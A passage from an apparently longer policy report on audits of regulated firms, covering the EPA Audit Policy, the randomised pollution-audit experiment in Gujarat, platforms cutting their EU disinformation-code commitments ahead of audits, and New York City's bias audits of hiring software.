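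California's SB 53 fits this pattern, because it required the safety frameworks that major developers already published but not the audits that the earlier, vetoed bill would have required. This is only one case, and the governor's objections to the earlier bill explain the difference between the bills better than research on public opinion does.

Dana and Nadler cite a theory that some firms exceed legal requirements to bring about tougher regulation, rather than avoid it, because it would cost their competitors more. They also cite work by Lyon and Maxwell on regulators who demand more from firms that have shown themselves to be green, since a regulator may expect a company to clean up if it can do so cheaply. An AI developer that commissions a very thorough audit could likewise face stricter demands, because it would show legislators that such audits are possible.

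### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to encourage voluntary checks while keeping its power to punish. Under its Audit Policy, which it introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, it reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. An environmental penalty usually has two parts. One takes away the money that the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, called the gravity-based penalty, reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA can waive the whole gravity-based penalty if the company meets nine conditions:

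- it found the violation through an audit or a similar system for checking compliance;
- it found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required;
- it told the EPA in writing within 21 days;
- it did so before the government or someone else was likely to find the violation anyway;
- it corrected the violation, normally within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent the violation from happening again;
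- it had not recently committed the same or a closely related violation;
- the violation caused no serious actual harm and broke no existing order or agreement;
- it cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first can still have the gravity-based penalty reduced by 75%. The EPA generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that reports in good faith. The policy is only a partial safe harbour, because the company still has to pay back any significant savings from noncompliance.

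Suppose a company saved $20,000 by installing a filter late and faces a gravity-based penalty of $80,000. If an inspector discovers the violation, the company pays $100,000. If the company discovers it through its own audit and reports it, it pays $20,000. If an employee notices it outside an audit and the company reports it, the company pays $40,000.

The incentive to report depends on inspections. Ignoring the cost of the filter, a company that cares only about money will report the violation after an audit if it thinks an inspector has more than a 20% chance of finding it, because $20,000 is then less than the expected penalty for staying silent. If inspectors rarely visit, even a generous discount won't persuade it. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the authorities had recently inspected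 them or taken certain other enforcement actions against them.

The condition that discovery be voluntary could cause crowding out if a legislature later made audits compulsory. Companies would lose the penalty discount for violations that the compulsory audit found, so they would have less reason to look hard. The same could happen in AI if a law protected developers who voluntarily reported problems, but not when an annual compliance audit had uncovered those problems. A legislature could avoid this by protecting prompt reports whether the problem was found by a voluntary check or a compulsory audit.

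### Inspections, threats and follow-through

Companies that report a violation under the Audit Policy also commit to policing their own conduct. They can break this commitment quite easily, since the EPA can't watch every factory. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies kept it, using data on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through.

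Short and Toffel use motivation to explain why inspections helped and explicit threats didn't, though both put pressure on companies. Regular inspections remind a company that compliance matters and reassure it that competitors can't cheat, but leave it to decide whether to police itself. A direct threat gives a company a reason to sign up even if it doesn't intend to change, and may weaken the motivation of people who would have made the effort anyway, as the fine did in the day-care experiment.

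However, threats may have attracted less willing companies. Suppose ten companies volunteer without a threat and eight keep their word. A threat then brings in ten more, of which three keep theirs. The proportion that follow through falls from 80% to 55%, but the number rises from eight to eleven, and the threat hasn't weakened anyone's motives. A regulator could still find threats useful if they only attracted less willing companies, but would want to avoid them if Short and Toffel's explanation is right. Short and Toffel's finding about the proportion of companies that keep their commitments doesn't show which policy produces the most compliance overall.

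Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that voluntarily reported their own violations went on to comply better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had also started to inspect these facilities less, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable. By treating a voluntary report as a sign of effective self-policing, regulators could spend more time on other facilities.

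The companies in these studies chose whether to report, which makes the results less certain. A factory that hires a capable environmental manager may both report an old violation and pollute less afterwards, even if the Audit Policy has no effect. Regulators don't choose inspection sites at random either, so heavily inspected facilities could differ from others in ways missing from the data. Still, facilities with more inspections tend to have more problems, which would usually make inspections look less effective than they are.

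The two results are also in tension. If companies keep their commitments partly because of inspections, a regulator that rewards them with fewer inspections removes some of the pressure that made them reliable. The facilities in Toffel and Short's study improved despite this relief, so a moderate reduction seems safe, at least where companies know that inspectors can return. Stopping inspections altogether would be riskier. The same applies to a legislature that wants to exempt AI developers from official scrutiny because they have passed a voluntary audit. It could instead allow less frequent inspections, keep the right to inspect without notice, and make developers with a poor record the last to receive any relief.

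## Compulsory pollution audits in Gujarat

A regulator can safely inspect companies less often only if it can trust outside auditors' reports on them. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996, but for years the regulator didn't believe the reports. Researchers later measured the same pollution themselves, which showed how inaccurate the audits were. They also tested the effect of changing how auditors were hired and paid at about half of the factories.

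### A duty to buy an audit

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) traces the scheme to a 1995 lawsuit in which farmers accused the state government of letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering annual audits to supplement inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff to visit every plant. 3ie funds development research and helped pay for the experiment described below.

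The most polluting plants had to use an engineering college or similar institution as their auditor. Plants in the next tier, mostly textile factories, had to hire a private audit firm. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees, and the Board recertified them every two years. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. If a plant filed no report, the Board could close it or cut off its water and electricity. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, which created a conflict of interest. An auditor might lose a client by reporting a violation and could expect more work if it had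 a reputation for leniency.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

Even a clean plant had little reason to pay for a proper audit. It would have cost at least 25,000 rupees more than the cheapest report, so it was worth buying only if someone rewarded the plant by that much for an honest result. Lenders could do this for small British companies, but in Gujarat the main reader was the Board, which distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the Board never used them. According to Pande (2016), a teaching case on the scheme, the court refused in 2010 and ordered the Board to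 make sure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives."

### The experiment

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the Board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing rules as a control group. The new system had four parts:

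- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
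- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors didn't know their work might be checked. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups.

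### How inaccurate the audits were

The back-checks revealed widespread false reporting in the control group. For particulate matter, the dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found 19% in that range.

The next table covers all the pollutants in the study. Its figures are approximate shares of readings, calculated from the paper's statistical estimates.

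| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

In the control group, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced this to about 5 points and removed about two-thirds of the excess readings just below the limit.

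Readings can cluster just below a limit without any false reporting, because plants may clean up only as much as the law requires. But then the back-checks should have found the same cluster. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, which might explain part of the gap. It doesn't explain why the back-checks found more plants with very low dust readings than the auditors did. Made-up readings could explain that, because an auditor who invents a figure just below the limit will miss very clean plants as well as dirty ones.

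Some audit firms worked for both the treatment and control groups at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on better auditors joining the treatment group, and lack of skill can't have been the main problem before.

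### The effect on pollution

Treatment plants reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to control plants. J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

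The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily on other occasions.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Without those penalties, the Board might have received much better information but seen little change in pollution.

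Under both systems, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though audits were mandatory. Among plants that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants in the control group had avoided filing.

The same team ran a parallel trial of more frequent government inspections. Their report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year and the Board cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The estimates from the two trials are too imprecise to show that honest audits work better than extra inspections.

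Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They stress that these figures are rough. The benefit estimate is based on pollution charges in China and Colombia, and the cost estimate leaves out most of what plants spent on reducing their pollution.

### Which part of the system worked

Plants in the treatment group got random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without supervision, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent readings. Back-checks alone would still let plants choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment alone would still let them bargain the fee below the cost of the work.

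The bonus began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants when the bonus started. This suggests that auditors became more honest in response, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Back-checks may also have mattered by themselves, since auditors reported more accurately on control plants after a recent back-check of one of their clients.

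This uncertainty matters because the Board adopted only part of the package. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials still reviewed reports themselves and had not introduced on-site back-checks. If auditors in the experiment were honest because they might be back-checked, the statewide scheme could be much less effective than the experimental one. India's national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

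### Could bad compulsory audits crowd out good ones?

Poor compulsory audits might make people trust all audits less, including those that careful firms would have bought voluntarily. The experiment did not test this, because both groups of plants were legally required to be audited and the researchers didn't measure voluntary audits. But the results do show how uninformative an audit could be.

Suppose auditors correctly reported every reading that was within the limit, but also reported some readings over the limit as compliant. The figures in the table then imply that only about 66% of the "compliant" readings at control plants were true (56 out of 85). Without an audit, a reader would have put the chance of compliance at 56%, so a "compliant" report raised that estimate by just 10 points. At treatment plants, about 92% of "compliant" readings were true under the same assumption, 30 points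 above the estimate without an audit.

In an invented example, a clean plant wants to reassure a foreign clothing company. Each point of extra confidence is worth 1,500 rupees to the plant, and an honest audit costs 40,000. If the company trusts audits as much as the treatment results would justify, the audit is worth 45,000 rupees to the plant, so the plant buys it. If the company trusts audits only as much as the control results would justify, the audit is worth 15,000 rupees and the plant doesn't buy it. Hiring a scrupulous auditor doesn't help the plant unless the company can tell that the auditor is scrupulous.

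Bad audits could also drive good auditors out of the market. In their report to 3ie, Duflo and colleagues write that many of the auditors whom the Board considered most reputable had scaled back or closed their audit business to focus on consulting. These auditors said they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. Much of the demand was for cheap reports, which made it harder for a careful plant to find a careful auditor, even though a legal duty is supposed to expand the supply of auditing.

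Some auditors still reported accurately. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the accuracy of 17 audit firms hired by plants in the control group. The worst under-reported pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no clear bias. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with only 17 firms this difference could easily be due to chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors as a signal to the Board, whose head said it knew which auditors were good.

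If this explanation is right, poor compulsory audits needn't destroy the value of good ones, provided that the reader knows the auditors well. The Board had years of experience with them, which a foreign buyer or a family living downstream would not have. There may also have been little voluntary auditing in Gujarat to crowd out. When Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered copying Gujarat's scheme, one obstacle was that they had no pool of third-party auditors.

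### Audits of other things

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. One mismatch might be due to chance, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the back-checks is almost certainly doing something wrong. The checks were also cheap, at about $180 per plant per year.

An auditor's judgement about how well a company manages risk is much harder to check. A second reviewer might disagree in good faith, and the managers will have had time to prepare better answers. A regulator could still verify that the auditor read the records and interviewed the people listed in its report. That would catch auditors who skip the work, but not those who do it and then reach a lenient conclusion. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer could backfire, because they might try to guess what the reviewer would say.

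AI audits are likely to include both evidence that is easy to recheck and evidence that is hard to recheck. A second team with the same access to a model could repeat many of the tests on it, but would find it harder to repeat an assessment of whether senior staff take the results seriously. Illinois's compulsory audits will include evidence that is hard to recheck, and developers there will choose their own auditors, subject to independence rules.

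Random assignment may also be harder to copy. Gujarat had 34 to 42 active audit firms, and almost any of them could audit any plant because they all measured the same pollutants. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments longer than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's business. In a market with only a few specialist auditors, random assignment would give less protection, because each auditor would soon meet the same clients again. Auditors in such a market have more reason to protect their reputations, but Duflo and colleagues, citing recent American experience, doubt that this is enough without oversight.

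Reform would probably achieve less in a market where audits were already better. Duflo and colleagues expect false reporting to be less common at Gujarat's most polluting plants, because the colleges that audit those plants are mostly non-profit and may care more about their reputations. However, the researchers have no data on those audits.

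## The EU disinformation code before and after it became subject to audit

Unlike the factories in Gujarat, which couldn't choose the pollution limits that auditors checked them against, large online platforms in the European Union (EU) could choose which of their commitments would be audited. They had signed a voluntary code on disinformation, and before the EU began to require annual audits, each company could decide which commitments to keep. On average, they dropped almost a third. The wording of the code hardly changed, so this case offers unusually direct evidence on whether companies promise less when auditors will check their promises.

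### From a voluntary code to auditable commitments

The European Commission initiated the code in 2018, and several platforms and advertising associations signed it. Critics said that its commitments were vague and that it lacked measurable goals and independent checks (Mündges and Park, 2024, *But did they really?*). In June 2022, 34 companies and organisations signed a stronger version with 128 specific measures. Under one group of measures, for example, platforms would help create and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to platform data, and would share data through that body.

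The Code of Conduct on Disinformation allows companies to decline to sign measures that aren't relevant to their services if they explain why. The largest platforms report every six months on what they have done to implement the measures they signed.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate. The law doesn't say exactly what a platform must do about disinformation, and the drafters of the 2022 code hoped it would fill this gap. The signatories asked for official recognition in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the code in February 2025, effective 1 July.

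Recognition gave the disinformation code legal effect. Companies still choose whether to sign it, but the Commission now uses it as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 37, independent auditors also check each year whether the largest platforms have kept the commitments they signed. A platform that receives a negative finding has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report to the Commission.

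Signing is still optional, and any signatory can leave by notifying the code's task-force, as Twitter (now X) did in 2023. But Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that refusing to take part without a valid explanation can count against a platform under the DSA. A platform that stays out has to show that its own measures work at least as well.

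Signatories that wanted to change their commitments before recognition could submit a revised list with their request. Regulators would then assess the code based on the revised lists.

### What the companies dropped

The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation that has signed the code, compared them with the 2022 lists for eleven services. It counted four commitments as measures, for a total of 132. The services had signed an average of 76.8 measures each in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

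| Service | Measures signed in 2022 | Measures signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search (Microsoft) | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube (Google) | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 113 | 96 | −15% |
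| Facebook (Meta) | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp (Meta) | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger (Meta) | 34 | 31 | −9% |

Microsoft's three services account for 46% of all measures dropped, so the average depends heavily on one company's decision. The cuts also varied a good deal by topic.

| Topic | Average signed in 2022 | Average signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
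| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising next to disinformation | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| The code's public transparency website | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| The code's permanent task-force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

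The 31% figure understates the drop in what platforms promised to do about disinformation, because it includes three topics (monitoring, the website and the task-force) that concern the running of the code itself. Platforms kept most of the measures on those topics. The average number of other measures fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8.

Companies had to give reasons, and some were weak. LinkedIn said the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. Democracy Reporting International points out that LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its responses. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube.

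Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reports that TikTok said it would keep certain fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram but warned that it might reconsider. If Meta withdrew from them, TikTok could too.

### Did the prospect of audits cause the cuts?

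LinkedIn provides the clearest sign that audits mattered. It cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from commitments on media literacy, safe design and tools for checking where content came from, and it complained that terms such as "critical thinking" were open to interpretation. Microsoft Advertising withdrew from a measure that would have let third parties audit its reports and its enforcement of advertising policies. It may have wanted less scrutiny, or thought that a voluntary audit would duplicate the new compulsory ones.

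Democracy Reporting International considers the concern about audits weak, because the code's specific indicators make it easier to audit than the DSA itself. For media literacy, for example, a platform can count how many people saw its material. But a company that doubts it will meet a commitment has more to fear from a specific indicator than a vague one, because an auditor can more easily show that it failed.

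Companies also had recent evidence that auditors would find fault. In the first round of DSA audits, in 2024, all 19 platforms except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives figures from the audit firm KPMG showing that 11% of opinions on individual obligations were negative. At that rate, LinkedIn could have expected an audit of its commitments under the code to produce about eleven negative findings on its original 99 measures and about five on the 47 it kept.

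Several other things changed at around the same time. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, because it found the definitions in a new EU regulation too broad to apply reliably. Google, Microsoft and TikTok then dropped all their political advertising measures on the grounds that they banned such advertising. Democracy Reporting International objects that a ban needs enforcing, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. Advertising rules can explain only part of the decline. Excluding political advertising, the average still fell from 67.3 measures to 48.5, a drop of 28%.

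Politics in the United States could explain more of the cuts. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes there, and the incoming administration was expected to oppose European regulation of American platforms. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, argues that political backing from Washington may be weakening platforms' incentive to comply. That explanation fits the large cuts to fact-checking, but it fits the differences between companies less well, because Meta made the smallest cuts and Microsoft the largest. If we leave out fact-checking as well as political advertising, the average still fell by 24%.

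New law had also made some commitments less useful. All the platforms withdrew from the commitment to fund an independent body that would vet researchers. The DSA has its own procedure for giving approved researchers access to data, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for it in July 2025. Platforms may reasonably have seen little point in paying for a parallel system, although Democracy Reporting International notes that work on the independent body was already under way.

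Signatories to a similar code on illegal hate speech faced the same annual audits. The European Commission lists seven very large platforms that signed it, including X, which had left the disinformation code. Agence Europe calls this contrast paradoxical, but differences between the commitments may explain it. Platforms already have legal duties to deal with illegal content, while most disinformation is lawful, so a promise to pay fact-checkers goes well beyond what the law clearly requires. Companies seem willing to accept audits of work they must do anyway, and more reluctant when an audit would turn extra effort into something close to a duty. This comparison covers only whether companies signed, and they could have signed the hate speech code while promising less than before.

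WhatsApp and Messenger are a weak control group, even though they were in principle outside the scope of the DSA. They cut only 9% of the measures they had signed, but most of those measures concerned the running of the code, which other services mostly kept too, so they had little else to drop.

The prospect of audits probably contributed to the cuts, particularly at Microsoft, but we can't say how much. The 31% fall also doesn't measure the full effect of recognition. Without recognition, leaving the code would have had no legal consequences, and some platforms might have followed X once the political climate changed. Recognition may therefore have discouraged platforms from leaving while encouraging those that stayed to promise less.

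### How much was lost in practice

When a platform drops a commitment it never carried out, its behaviour doesn't change. We can judge how common this was using Mündges and Park's study of the first reports under the 2022 code, which platforms published in early 2023. Pairs of researchers reviewed 859 pages and scored the report on each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3).

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok averaged 2.0. Their descriptions were incomplete for 49% of the measures that required them, and their figures were missing, incomplete or unreliable for 58% of the measures that required figures. Twitter, which left the code a few months later, scored the minimum on everything. Some answers did not address the question. When asked about tools for media literacy, for example, Meta described an Instagram campaign that told young people about privacy settings and screen time.

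Platforms tended to drop measures that they had reported on badly. Their reporting scored lowest on support for researchers (1.6) and support for fact-checkers (1.7), and they dropped more than half of the measures in each area. But they kept most of their commitments on fake accounts and other manipulation, even though they gave inadequate figures for 94% of the measures on that topic. LinkedIn's complaint about vague terms is harder to accept because platforms gave their most complete descriptions in the section on users, which covers media literacy and safe design.

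Differences between companies are less informative. Microsoft had the lowest score and made the deepest cuts, but the four companies' scores ranged only from 1.9 to 2.1. Meta and TikTok both scored 2.0, yet TikTok cut 37% of its measures while Meta's four services cut 13%.

Mündges and Park measured how well companies reported, so their study can't show how many of the dropped commitments companies had been keeping. A platform that reported poorly may still have acted, and a complete report can be wrong. TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly users, which Mündges and Park find implausibly low because Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%.

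A fall in the number of measures a platform has signed up to does not show whether the platform is doing less. Suppose a platform signs up to 80 measures, carries out 40, and then drops 30. If it had carried out none of those 30, it still does the same 40 things and now keeps 80% of its commitments instead of 50%. If it had been carrying out 15 of them, it now carries out only 25 of its remaining 50 measures, so it does less than before and still keeps only 50% of its commitments. The published count falls from 80 to 50 in both cases.

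There were probably some losses of the second kind. Many fact-checking organisations depend on platforms for funding, and Google and Microsoft no longer promise to support them. The public could also lose information, because the platforms' reports under the code had been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied for access to public data under the DSA and how many applications platforms accepted.

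Companies have a reason to promise less when a law requires audits only against their own promises. The DSA limits this problem somewhat by requiring platforms to reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign the disinformation code, but that helps only if the Commission is willing to reject weak alternatives. The Commission endorsed the code three weeks after publishing the platforms' shorter lists of commitments. AI developers could also promise less, since they write their own safety frameworks and can choose whether to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

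### The first reports and audits under the new status

In March 2026, platforms published their first reports since the code was recognised, covering July to December 2025. A second set, covering January to June 2026, followed in September. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes the code as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for the platforms that comply with it.

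The reports show activity more clearly than results. Meta reported removing 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, of which 67,225, or about 1.2%, had broken its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) points out that such figures don't show how many bad advertisements Meta missed, or how many people saw the others before they were removed. Companies also count their actions in different ways. Meta's report is more informative about Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. Meta had not introduced them in Europe during this period, and observers had expected it to review its fact-checking commitments when it did.

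Outside tests of platforms' conduct are less favourable. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a 2026 investigation in which two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 videos in French and Spanish. YouTube never answered, while TikTok restricted only a small minority of the videos and reversed none of its decisions on appeal. Both organisations have signed the code and have an interest in platforms taking fact-checkers seriously. Without a similar test from before July 2025, we also can't tell whether the platforms' conduct had improved or worsened.

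The code entered the DSA audits only in their third round, which covers 2025–2026. Negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, but neither round covered the code. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December 2026, before companies had published all of the documents, and the code is not among the five themes they identify.

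Many auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were investigating, because the regulators had evidence the auditors couldn't see. KPMG, for instance, gave no opinion on how TikTok protected minors or on its tools for reporting illegal content. The Commission opened a case against Meta in 2024 that included its handling of disinformation campaigns. If auditors treat the code's commitments on disinformation in the same way, they may leave out the ones that platforms are most likely to have broken.

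Platforms also influence the standard they have to meet. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation requires them to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and it allows these to differ between companies. Stephan Mündges, by then at the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, says in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) that this leaves platforms a good deal of "wiggle room".

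### Supporters and critics

Mündges still thinks recognition is useful, because platforms that withdraw from a measure have to show that their alternative works. Stanislav Matejka, vice-chair of a European association of media regulators, told Jahangir that the code's specific measures help the Commission judge what each platform has done.

Other supporters have put effort into the code since it gained legal status. In its *Report September 2025* (2025), the fact-checkers' network EFCSN says it chose to report on the code although it was not strictly required to. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) announced in October 2026 that a French group working on climate information had signed at the Commission's invitation. This is some evidence that legal weight can attract voluntary participation. But these organisations face no DSA audit themselves,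 and taking part puts them in a better position to press the platforms.

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that has long criticised the code, argues that the code wastes effort campaigners need for enforcing the DSA. A platform can sign, report selectively and still fail to reduce disinformation, and the code provides no penalty. That objection is weaker than before recognition, since platforms must now respond to negative audit findings and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA. The power to fine remains largely untested for disinformation. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned advertising transparency and misleading verification badges.

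The group's other main criticism is that nobody has defined success. Platforms count labels, deleted posts and banned accounts, but success depends on whether the people who spread disinformation lose reach, money and influence. The 2022 code provided for "structural indicators" to measure this, but Mündges and Park found that signatories had missed their own deadline for the first set. The Commission and the Board were still asking for the indicators when they endorsed the code in 2025. Without them, auditors can confirm that a platform took the steps it promised, but not that those steps reduced disinformation.

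## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

Online platforms in the EU could shorten the list of commitments that auditors would check. Employers in New York City have even more freedom, because in practice they decide whether their hiring software needs an audit. The city has enforced an audit requirement since July 2023, but few employers have published an audit, so it's hard to tell whether the law changed what employers and software vendors did voluntarily or whether most of them have carried on as before.

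### What the law requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give applicants a score, ranking, category or recommendation, if the result will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. A program that scores CVs could fall under the law even if a manager makes the final decision, because early screening counts. The law does not cover software that searches for people who haven't yet applied.

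The department's rule defines "substantially assist" narrowly. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as an interviewer's opinion. An employer that weights a software score at 40% and the CV and a test at 30% each would need an audit, but not if it weighted all three equally and never let the score overrule the others.

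An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either.
- The employer must publish a summary on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group.
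- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on its careers page is enough.

The city doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay them, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool because of what the audit finds, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

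### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

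The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

A second auditor with the same data could easily recheck these figures, but they cover only part of what an employer might want to know. A tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to 1 and be useless for hiring. The law doesn't require auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability, and ratios for small groups are unreliable. In an example in the city's rule, 3 of 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. If one more of the 12 women had scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.44.

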